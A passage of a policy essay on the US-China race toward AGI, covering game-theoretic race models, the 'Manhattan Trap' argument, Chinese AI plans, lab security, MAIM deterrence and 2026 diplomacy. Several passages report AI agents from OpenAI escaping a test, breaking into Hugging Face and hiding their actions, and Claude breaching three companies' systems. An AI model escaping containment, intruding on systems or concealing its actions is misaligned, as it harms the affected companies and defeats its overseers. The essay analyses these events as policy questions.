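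If the states are only moderately hostile, or the follower's technology is too weak to win, the follower waits, and the danger rises when it catches up. If they are very hostile and the follower already has technology that might work, it gambles. Catching up then reduces the danger, because the follower can compete with a version it understands. Stafford and his co-authors compare this to runners near the end of a race. Someone far behind accepts defeat, and two runners who are level won't risk disqualification, but a runner who is slightly behind may see cutting a corner as the only way to win.

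China may be in that last position, since its relations with the United States are hostile and its developers are behind but very capable. Export controls that keep them slightly behind could then be worse for safety than either an even race or an insurmountable American lead. This is speculative, and Stafford and colleagues warn against using their results to decide how wide the gap should be. They think reducing hostility may work better. Most factors in their model can make the race safer or more dangerous depending on the circumstances, but more enmity never makes it safer.

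Their model also shows how safety research could increase the chance of disaster. In one numerical example with low enmity, neither state used its most powerful version while that version carried more than about a 20% risk of disaster. When the risk dropped just below 17%, both states used it at every stage, and the total chance of disaster rose. Only much larger safety improvements brought that total back down.

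### When secrets make a race safer

Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that giving teams more information about capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. Suppose two teams are as hostile as their model allows, and differences in capability can be up to three times as large as the advantage a team gets from dropping all its precautions. Under their formulas, the chance of disaster is zero if no team knows any capability, including its own, about 15% if each team knows only its own, and about 30% if everyone knows everything. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When everyone knows everything, two strong teams will both cut corners if they see they are nearly level.

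Emery-Xu and colleagues showed that this depends on how much luck the race involves. They replaced the rule that the highest score always wins with a probability:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead in score))

The number m measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if m is 1 and 98% of the time if m is 20. A more decisive race is usually more dangerous, because dropping a precaution then raises a state's chance of winning more. When m is extremely large and capabilities are public, the leader's safety is again d/e. In the example Emery-Xu and his co-authors plot, openness is more dangerous than secrecy only when m is above 6. Below that, openness is safer because states often discover that they are far apart and compete less hard.

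A race can become more decisive as the route to the goal gets clearer. In 1939 and 1940, scientists' estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the Americans had a good idea of what a bomb required, and money and secrecy followed. AI developers have had a fairly clear route since they found that larger training runs tend to produce better models. A government that spends tens of billions on computing is acting as if this will continue, and its rivals may conclude that it will.

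Emery-Xu and his co-authors support their argument with historical cases. Khrushchev boasted about missiles that he never showed anyone, and the Americans assumed the worst and had built more than a thousand missiles of their own by 1965. The Soviet Union did show the world Sputnik, and the United States, already close behind, rushed to launch its own satellite four months later. South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs without starting a race. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it. A critic could equally describe the missile gap as a case of too much publicity, since Khrushchev's boasting was partly what frightened the Americans.

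A secret state AGI programme might not be safer, even in a very decisive race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance. If the firms can hide their capabilities, they find it harder to keep to a slower pace, presumably because neither can tell whether the other is cheating.

### The Manhattan Trap

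In December 2024, a month after the US-China commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI, Katzke and Futerman (2024) published *The Manhattan Trap*, a reply to that kind of proposal. They argue that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. They examine what follows from these reasons without trying to show that the reasons are correct.

Their starting premise is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. Its capabilities would have to grow very suddenly, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. It would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, since a country that can still destroy American cities isn't at America's mercy. Both conditions are doubtful, because spies might copy the system soon after it was built and Fearon's countermeasures might preserve deterrence. *The Myth of the AI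 Race*, published in Foreign Affairs in January 2026, denies that either country can achieve true dominance in technology. But if the premise is wrong, so is the best argument for a crash programme. The two countries would still compete over who makes better use of AI, which Katzke and Futerman don't oppose.

They also assume that states are rational, understand what superintelligence could do and want above all to survive. American officials during the missile gap were not so well informed, partly because those who knew the truth kept it secret. Trump has said that he isn't concerned about AI causing human extinction, and a leader who ignores that risk won't be deterred by it. If these assumptions are wrong, states are more likely to race, but that doesn't make racing a better choice.

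Katzke and Futerman argue that under these premises a race could cause a war. A Chinese government that saw the United States approaching superintelligence would expect to lose its independence for good, so it might attack American data centres or chip factories while it still could. It would have no reason to attack if it hadn't noticed the danger, but then it wouldn't be racing either. It would also have no reason to attack if the American project were secret, though a project this large is hard to hide, or if it expected to win, though the race would then have to be so close that neither side had time for safety.

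The obvious objection is that attacking a nuclear power is itself a good way not to survive. In the early 1960s American officials considered striking China's nuclear facilities before its first test, and they decided against it. Katzke and Futerman reply that a government might think it could keep a limited strike or a cyberattack from escalating. The historical comparison also has a flaw, because the first Chinese bomb was never going to put the United States at China's mercy. (Some strategists think that the threat of sabotage could instead keep both sides cautious.)

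The next danger is losing control of the system. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but they argue that it is more likely if the premise about military advantage is true, because the sudden progress that would produce such an advantage would leave little time for testing. Losing control would also be worse in that case, because the system could by assumption defeat any army sent to stop it. One objection is that AI capable of such rapid progress could also speed up research on controlling it, and the leader could pause to allow time for this. That might work, but the leader would be relying on safety research done by a system it didn't yet know how to trust.

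Finally, Katzke and Futerman argue that winning the race could destroy the liberal democracy that the United States would be trying to protect. Whoever controlled a system that could overpower China could also overpower Congress and the courts. A race would put that power in a few hands, quickly and in secret. But a private company might hold the same power with even less oversight, and the United States remained a democracy after building the atomic bomb in secret. The bomb is only partly comparable, because a president can't use it to replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse to join a coup.

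One safeguard would be to build systems that put constitutional principles above their operators' instructions, just as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. Katzke and Futerman think that a superintelligence would need this safeguard, but that a race may leave too little time to build it in. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the company's limits on how its AI can be used suggests that governments won't always welcome an AI that can refuse instructions.

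### What winning alone is worth

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states are in a trust dilemma, where each would rather hold back if the other does. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, where each would rather race whatever the other does. In their numerical example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

Suppose a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability p. Holding back is then worth 10p on average to the government, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is more than one ninth, or about 11%. Even very imperfect inspections could give the government that much confidence.

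This depends almost entirely on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone. If a government valued that at 9, it would have to be more than 50% confident that its rival would cooperate before cooperating itself. If it valued racing alone at 12, more than a successful agreement, it would race whatever its rival did. The game can't show which value is right. People who expect to control superintelligence and trust the American government with it will choose a high one. Katzke and Futerman choose a low one because they think the winner might well be destroyed by war, by its own superintelligence or by a coup.

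They also describe how a rational state could decide to race even though it takes extinction seriously. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If it considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, building is the smaller risk. An agreement that brought the chance of China building it below 10% would reverse the decision.

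Such an agreement would require inspectors to distinguish a superintelligence project from ordinary use of AI. Katzke and Futerman think the size of the data centres would reveal such a project, but concede that detection would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites. Companies now build enormous data centres to serve their customers, so size alone is weaker evidence than it would have been a few years ago.

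### Chinese plans and Chinese companies

If China isn't trying to reach AGI first, an American crash programme can't be a response to a Chinese one. Few published Chinese documents point to such an effort. AI Plus, the government's main plan for AI, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's May 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The five-year plan released that March says that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which is weak language compared with the "extraordinary measures" the Communist Party had recommended for breakthroughs in chips.

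Translation makes these documents harder to interpret. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which could describe any model useful in many industries. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top leadership, used the term when it called for attention to the technology's development. An American reader could take this as the start of a race to AGI, or as a reaction to ChatGPT, which had come out five months earlier.

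The Chinese government's actions are better evidence of its aims than the words it uses. Transformer reports that it has made no concerted effort to centralize control of the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI on the American pattern would require. Its economic planners have compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years ahead.

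Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a starting point and superintelligence the goal. Alibaba had planned to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years. The four biggest American spenders plan to invest that much in less than a month. Chinese scientists also disagree more about how to get to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs an AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, a winner of computing's Turing Award, both think AGI needs a body to interact with the physical world.

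### Who says there is a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and the researcher Kristy Loke argued in a 2025 essay for The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers don't expect AGI soon. They say the race to AGI is between American companies, which cite the prospect of Chinese AGI when they lobby, for example for access to copyrighted data. Elsewhere, Ó hÉigeartaigh has called the story of a race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", because it could come true if enough people act on it.

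Claims of an AI race with China predate ChatGPT. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to compete with it. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch. In 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for Trump's AI Action Plan. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) finds that the Cold War comparison stems largely from securitisation, as officials and commentators treat AI's military uses as vital to national security.

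Other academics agree that China isn't racing. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in *Against racing to AGI* that they didn't think there was currently a race to AGI, and in October 2026 Rendall and colleagues wrote that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. These sources are less independent than they seem, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worked on both papers and the Transformer article's author has written a paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh. All of them also favour cooperation with China, which gives them a reason to read the evidence hopefully.

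The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) takes the opposite view, describing two barely controlled AI races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. The best argument for his view is that a secret programme wouldn't appear in published plans, just as nobody could have learned of the Manhattan Project from Roosevelt's budget. China has shown some signs of treating its AI researchers as a strategic asset. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report that China had told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. But Chinese developers still release many of their best models for anyone to download, which would be strange if China were secretly racing to build advanced AI.

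A lack of chips might also explain China's restraint. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that applying AI widely suits a country with plenty of industry and data but few advanced chips. If that is the main reason, Beijing's priorities could change once Huawei makes better chips or Nvidia sells China more. A Chinese company might also come close to AGI without any state plan, and the government could then quickly take an interest.

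On balance, the evidence suggests that China is competing hard in AI but hasn't made AGI a national project. The American government hasn't fully done so either. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". An American crash programme to build AGI first could therefore start a race between the two governments. China couldn't quickly match the spending while it was short of chips, so America's lead might hold for some years. But China could respond immediately by keeping its research secret, withdrawing from talks or taking less care over safety.

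A little evidence suggests that American talk of a race already makes caution harder to defend in China. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at one of the meetings said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safeguards.

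## Whether state pursuit can steady AI development

Some people who fear a race to AGI still want the government to pursue AGI, because they expect companies to race regardless of what the state does. They think a government could slow everyone down at the most dangerous moment, protect models from theft, or discourage a rival from racing at all.

### Buying time with a lead

Suppose an American laboratory builds an AI that can do most AI research on its own, then gets alarming results from its safety tests and needs six months to find out what is wrong. If China is two years behind, the laboratory can take the six months and still be a year and a half ahead. But if China is only two months behind, it catches up four months before the laboratory resumes work.

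Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that state pursuit could steady AI development in "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He wants the United States to build a lead and then "cash in" parts of it by delaying a new system or moving computing power from capabilities to safety research. He has little faith in a treaty, because two governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to sign one would also know how much they could gain by breaking it.

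Aschenbrenner doesn't think companies can use a lead this way. A company that stopped for six months would fall behind its American competitors long before it fell behind China, so the companies would have to stop together. He also doubts that regulators could make them do so. In *IV. The Project*, part of Situational Awareness, he imagines a year in which the facts change every week and officials have to make life-or-death decisions based on ambiguous test results. He compares this to fighting a war.

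Aschenbrenner predicts that the leading companies will "voluntarily" merge their work into a government-led project by 2027 or 2028. They might stay private, with a relationship to the Pentagon like Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's, while Congress paid trillions for chips and power. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials, because the Manhattan Project was hidden even from the vice president. He presents most of this as a forecast and admits he isn't confident the government would be competent.

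The plan works only if the lead is real and the government is willing to use it up by delaying for safety. In one of Aschenbrenner's own examples, officials are considering a three-month safety delay when they learn that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. They would be as tempted as any chief executive to skip the delay. They might even find it harder to stop, because they had persuaded Congress to pay for the project to beat China. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, raises this problem.

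President Trump's remarks in September 2026 offer a little evidence about whether leaders would use a lead in AI to slow down. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China by at least a year, perhaps a year and a half, and that some people said two. That is close to the lead Aschenbrenner hoped for. But Trump cited it as a reason not to open up American AI to China, and he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

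Trump may be wrong about the size of the lead. In 2025, the analysts Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney thought the two countries were probably only months apart, a view that Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) discuss in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Trump's remarks still suggest how a leader who believes in a large lead might use it. He could change his mind after a bad accident, and Aschenbrenner expects some terrifying demonstration to have that effect.

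Aschenbrenner's political forecasts have so far been less accurate than his technical ones. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds him more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions, and notes that commercial deals and looser export controls don't fit the security response he expected. The companies had not merged by late November 2026, and Congress had not approved even the Pentagon's $46 billion for computing. His forecasts run to 2028, so he could still be right.

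### One project instead of several

A merger might make AI safer even without a lead over China. Suppose five companies each have a 5% chance of building a superintelligence that escapes human control. If those risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

With a single project it would be 5%. The real difference would be smaller, because the companies use similar methods and would probably make similar mistakes. But each extra project is another chance for something to go wrong and gives the others a reason to hurry.

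Forethought accepts that a merger would reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside a single project can compete too, and a government could restrain separate companies by regulating them or holding shares in them. Competition also improves safety in some ways. Companies look for faults in one another's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and may build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

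The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooling every American company's chips could speed up the project and lengthen its lead, which would leave more time for caution later. But a large bureaucracy with fewer competing ideas could be slower. China might respond by merging its own developers or by trying harder to steal the American models. It might even blockade Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips come from.

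Forethought worries most that merging AI companies into one project would make it easier for a small group to seize power and keep it. While several companies have similar technology, people outside each company have the expertise to notice if its model secretly serves it, and a reason to say so. After a merger, there would be no such outsiders. The merged project would also have no competitor forcing it to sell its best systems, so everyone else might have to make do with much weaker ones. It would have closer ties to the president than any one of five companies could, because a president's time is limited.

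Aschenbrenner thinks the danger of concentrated power is a reason to put the government in charge. He argues that a chief executive who controlled a superintelligence could overthrow the government. The American armed forces could already kill almost every civilian in the country, but laws, courts and habits that have lasted for centuries stop them, including generals' refusal to follow illegal orders. He says companies' own safeguards collapsed the first time anyone tested them, presumably referring to OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

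This is a good argument against leaving superintelligence to a company's chief executive, but a weaker argument for giving it to a president, who could use it to replace the people who might refuse an order.

The state could let many companies adapt a merged project's models and sell access to them, require the project to publish its risk analyses, and forbid it from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. Forethought considers these rules weaker than competition, because a government can repeal a rule, while a company with rivals has to keep selling or go out of business. It tentatively concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good, but it is more confident that nobody should be sure either way.

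Two events in 2026 support the case for having several developers. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms for using its models because it was a separate company with other customers. A laboratory inside a government project would have found it much harder to refuse. The public also learned quickly about a serious accident in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to hide what they had done. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* describes the incident and Anthropic's disclosure that same month that its Claude model had breached three companies' systems. A secret project could have classified such accidents. But they happened at companies that were competing hard, and less hurried developers might have avoided them.

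### Keeping thieves out

A government that funds better AI may also be improving China's if Chinese spies can copy it. Harris and Harris (2025) consider this the most urgent problem in *America's Superintelligence Project*, and argue that the United States has no lead to lose until its laboratories are secure. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the consultancy Gladstone AI, spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including researchers at the leading companies, intelligence professionals and former special forces soldiers, some of whom visited data centres with them.

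They conclude that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American AI company. One researcher told them his colleagues joked that theirs was the leading Chinese AI laboratory, since China was probably spying on everything they did. American data centres also contain important Chinese-made parts, which could hide equipment for spying or sabotage. The security professionals they interviewed described a plausible sequence in which a US company gets close to superintelligence, China copies what it needs, quietly sabotages the company's further work, and lets its own firms finish developing the technology.

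The evidence is hard to check because many of the sources are anonymous and the report is partly redacted, so its main claim is its authors' judgement. Some incidents are on the public record, however. A former Google engineer stole AI trade secrets for Chinese firms, and Chinese hackers have targeted OpenAI's employees with deceptive emails.

Companies have a weak incentive to improve security. A former OpenAI researcher told the Harrises that the company's leaders understood the risk but didn't care. He guessed that they expected at most a minor penalty for bad security, while good security would slow them down and could make them lose the race. A state can change this by requiring the same protection of every company, so that none falls behind by adopting it. It also has intelligence about foreign spies that no company can collect.

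Forethought suggests that the government could provide strong security to several companies without owning or merging them. A single project would be easier to defend in some ways, because it would have fewer systems to guard and more money to guard them. But it would also be a more tempting target, so attacks might come sooner and be more serious. Harris and Harris want construction of secure facilities to start before any national project exists, because the buildings and parts can take years and nobody can add the security afterwards.

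Tight security would also shrink the pool of researchers. According to Harris and Harris, a large fraction of the researchers at the leading American laboratories are Chinese nationals. Aschenbrenner's version of the project includes extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. Some of the best researchers would fail the vetting or refuse to accept those conditions, and a few might take what they know to China.

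Better security alone would probably steady the race, because a leader whose work spies can't steal can use some of its lead to proceed more cautiously. But Harris and Harris also want the project to support an offensive intelligence campaign that disrupts similar projects in rival countries, and Chinese officials would find it hard to see such a project as defensive.

In the best-known security failures of July 2026, AI systems escaped without a spy breaking in. A sealed facility would help with that too, because an isolated network contains agents as well as blocking hackers, but it wouldn't prevent every mistake. Claude got internet access during its tests because someone had configured them wrongly.

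### Letting rivals threaten each other's projects

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, believes that the United States can't win a race to superintelligence safely, however well it guards its laboratories. He developed an alternative with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI and is now Meta's chief AI officer. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked.

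Like Katzke and Futerman, they expect a state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence to try to stop the project while it still can. They think the attempt would probably succeed, because the data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, the companies are poorly defended, and the chips come from a fragile supply chain. If both sides know this, neither gains much by racing to build superintelligence.

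Hendrycks and his co-authors oppose a Manhattan Project for AGI because it assumes that China would accept permanent inferiority, or the risk of everyone's death, without trying to prevent either. They would rather the United States compete by using AI to strengthen its economy and armed forces, and keep the most dangerous systems away from terrorists.

The threatened state would begin with spying and covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, then move on to overt cyberattacks. Bombing a data centre would be close to the last resort. Three measures are supposed to keep this from turning into a war. The two sides should tell each other in advance how they would respond to particular provocations, build large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and allow inspections so that neither attacks by mistake. Even without these measures, Hendrycks and Khoja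 write, a rational state that feared a rival's superintelligence would escalate.

### Detection, red lines and escalation

Critics doubt that a state could tell when to attack. The political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND fear premature attacks based on poor intelligence, and Jason Ross Arnold points out that a sudden advance could catch a rival unprepared. Hendrycks and Khoja discuss both objections in their reply.

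Suppose one in 20 large AI projects is a real attempt at superintelligence, and a very good intelligence agency spots 90% of those while wrongly suspecting only 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 projects, it would correctly identify 45 and wrongly suspect 95, so about two thirds of its warnings would be false alarms.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this danger comes from the race and would exist without their theory. Inspections and checks on where chips are could reduce it. They are right that a frightened government might attack no matter what theorists recommend. But they also want governments to accept sabotage more readily, and a government that sees sabotage as normal may order it on weaker evidence.

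Another objection is that nobody has said clearly enough what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that "AGI" would be too vague a threshold and propose "intelligence recursion" instead, meaning AI research done entirely by AI systems, with each generation designing the next. The researcher David Abecassis replies that recursion might produce superintelligence in days or weeks, too fast for a rival to react. Hendrycks and Khoja think months or years are more likely, and say that governments could agree on an earlier threshold if inspections let them enforce it.

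They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have hinted that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how devastating it would have to be, and nobody has tested the threat by shutting down the US power grid. The comparison is only partly convincing, because AI research inside a data centre is harder to detect than a blackout. The change to fully automated research may also be gradual. Insiders told Harris and Harris in February 2025 that AI was writing as much as half of their laboratory's code, and that they expected it to write three quarters by the end of that year. It isn't clear when a rival should conclude that people are no longer involved in the research.

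Rehman and his colleagues raise a different problem with deterrence. A state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or a rival sabotages it, so it may as well continue and hope the project survives.

Suppose that building superintelligence is worth V to a state, that a failed attempt costs it c, and that stopping is worth nothing. If the chance of sabotage is q, the state will carry on as long as

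(1 − q) × V > q × c

With V at 100 and c at 10, it would stop only if the chance of sabotage were above 91%, so the threat would hardly deter it. If a failed attempt also brought open cyberattacks and a serious risk of war, raising c to 100, a chance above 50% would be enough to stop it.

Hendrycks and Khoja in effect answer that c is large. A state that carried on would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, and by refusing to negotiate it would reveal its intentions and invite harsher measures. They add that threats could help even if they only steered a rival away from the riskiest methods, such as recursion. But the same reasoning makes the theory dangerous, since the threat is strongest when it could plausibly lead to war between nuclear powers. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and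 even so the United States was fighting a war there by 2026.

MAIM also conflicts with the plan to make American laboratories secure. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect their projects so heavily that a rival panics, whereas Harris and Harris want facilities that China can't cripple. A government could protect its models from terrorists and criminals without undermining MAIM, but it can't keep out a rival superpower and also leave that rival able to intervene. Neither Washington nor Beijing is known to have adopted MAIM as a doctrine, although both already pay for the spies and hackers it would need.

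### Developers ask for a slower pace

In a July 2026 appeal called "Pacing the Frontier", developers asked for help in slowing down. OpenAI's agents escaped that same month, which made the danger easier to picture. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, warned that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at the company, put the chance above 10%. Within days, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for slower development.

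In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei asked for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the companies to coordinate their pace, and for governments to cooperate internationally. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators whatever its competitors did, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). The evaluators would have access similar to an employee's, so they could check whether a company followed its own safety rules and report any misbehavior by its AI.

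A single company can admit evaluators without losing much business, but if it slowed down by itself, it would lose more because customers would go to a competitor. Companies that agreed among themselves to delay their products could be accused of breaking competition law. A state is well placed to solve both problems because it can impose the same delay on every company or give them permission to coordinate.

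### What Washington offered

On 19 September, President Trump vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry. Ten days later, he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

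The auditors meet part of Amodei's first request. A company that had publicly promised an audit would also be embarrassed to skip it. But the accord doesn't set a pace of development for any company, and one that slowed down would still do so at its own expense.

On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, 2026). The appointment made one senior official responsible for the subject. An intelligence chief is well placed to deal with espionage, but because his usual job is to watch foreign rivals, he may be less inclined to ask whether American companies should slow down.

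Leaders of other governments, including Finland's and Norway's, asked for more in a joint statement on 21 September, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They describe AI as extremely powerful and warn of serious risks if its development is not properly managed. They ask companies for mandatory tests before release and for independent evaluation, and they ask governments to share reports of serious accidents. They also want UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, verify that countries follow them, and convene governments when AI passes certain thresholds.

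Twenty-two leaders had signed by 23 September, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa and the European Commission, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The statement is not binding and does not define its thresholds. It also contains no call for a slowdown, which makes it milder in that respect than what Amodei and Altman had said a week earlier. The United States and China didn't sign. Neither did Britain, France, Japan or India, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026).

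### Talking to Beijing

Trump was more willing to deal with China directly. When Xi Jinping visited Washington that week, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI accidents and to hold regular talks. The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and expected a meeting by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

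The channel could be useful even if neither country slows down. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked a Chinese power grid, Chinese officials might take the attack for an act of war, and a quick warning could prevent retaliation. But the announcement didn't specify when the channel would open, which accidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to reveal, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). A government might be reluctant to report an accident that exposed how advanced its systems were.

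By 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more ambitious, telling the National Committee on US-China Relations that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes his speech. Shared testing methods wouldn't oblige anyone to delay a dangerous model, but they would make it easier for each side to believe the other had tested properly.

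Trump and Xi met again for an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The meeting came at an awkward time, three days after the US Commerce Department announced its restrictions on remote access to advanced chips. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that two Chinese ministries objected to the restrictions. Jensen Huang had also just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

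The main result on AI was a verbal agreement about weapons. Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents thought people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also reports the Chinese news agency's account, in which Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control.

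No written statement from the talks mentions the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. That makes it weaker in form than its predecessor from November 2024, when the White House put in writing that President Biden and Xi wanted humans to control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement is much broader, but it doesn't define a "major" action or what counts as involvement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

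The agreement is also odd given the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which was partly about fully autonomous weapons. If Trump meant what Bessent reported, then in Shenzhen he accepted a limit quite close to one his government had punished Anthropic for demanding.

On the same day, Trump told the assembled leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. He said the United States opposed "globalist regulation" or anything else that would control or stifle the technology, and would not let it happen. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's statement in a July speech in Shanghai that AI development should not be a "solo performance by a single country".

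Three days after the Shenzhen meeting, Alexandr Wang published an essay warning that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, reposted it and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence without waiting for 2027. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

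### Whether a state that funds AI also restrains it

In 2026 the American government funded AI and talked about its risks, but it restrained developers very little. It could have done more, because it controls export licences, federal permits and large contracts. It was willing to use such powers against Anthropic, but it did so to get fewer restrictions on AI. Some of the companies were asking for a slower pace at the time, so company resistance can't fully explain why the government did so little.

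Trump said China wanted to stop American progress because it was behind. He has a point, since a country that is behind gains when everyone slows down, and Xi gives up little by showing interest in human control while American chips remain scarce in China. The leaders who signed the September call may also have had little to give up. None of them governs a country with a leading frontier developer, so they were largely proposing to restrain companies in other countries.

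A government can fund AI development and still restrain it. The European Commission is putting billions into data centres while enforcing a law with binding safety duties for the most capable AI models. But its main worry is Europe's dependence on foreign AI, and Europe isn't ahead in AI. Restraint is harder for a government that thinks it is ahead. Judging by the evidence from 2026, such a government will talk to its rival about accidents and let companies hire auditors, but it won't ask its own developers to wait.

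## Public money spent on reducing the risk

A government that won't ask its developers to wait can still pay to make AI less dangerous. It can test models, fund research into controlling them, or reward companies for taking more care. Governments already do some of this, but on a far smaller scale than their programmes for using AI.

### Why companies spend too little on safety

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion could take a precaution that lowered the chance of a company-ending catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution would be worth about $1 billion to the developer's shareholders, so they would have no financial reason to spend more than that. Everyone else would be safer too, but none of them would pay the developer for it. The executives would also die in an extinction, which gives them some reason to be careful, but their caution doesn't protect them from a competitor's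 mistake.

Economists call this kind of safety a public good, because people benefit whether or not they pay. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies also have less incentive to prevent harm that is spread across many people, comes late or is hard to trace to its source.

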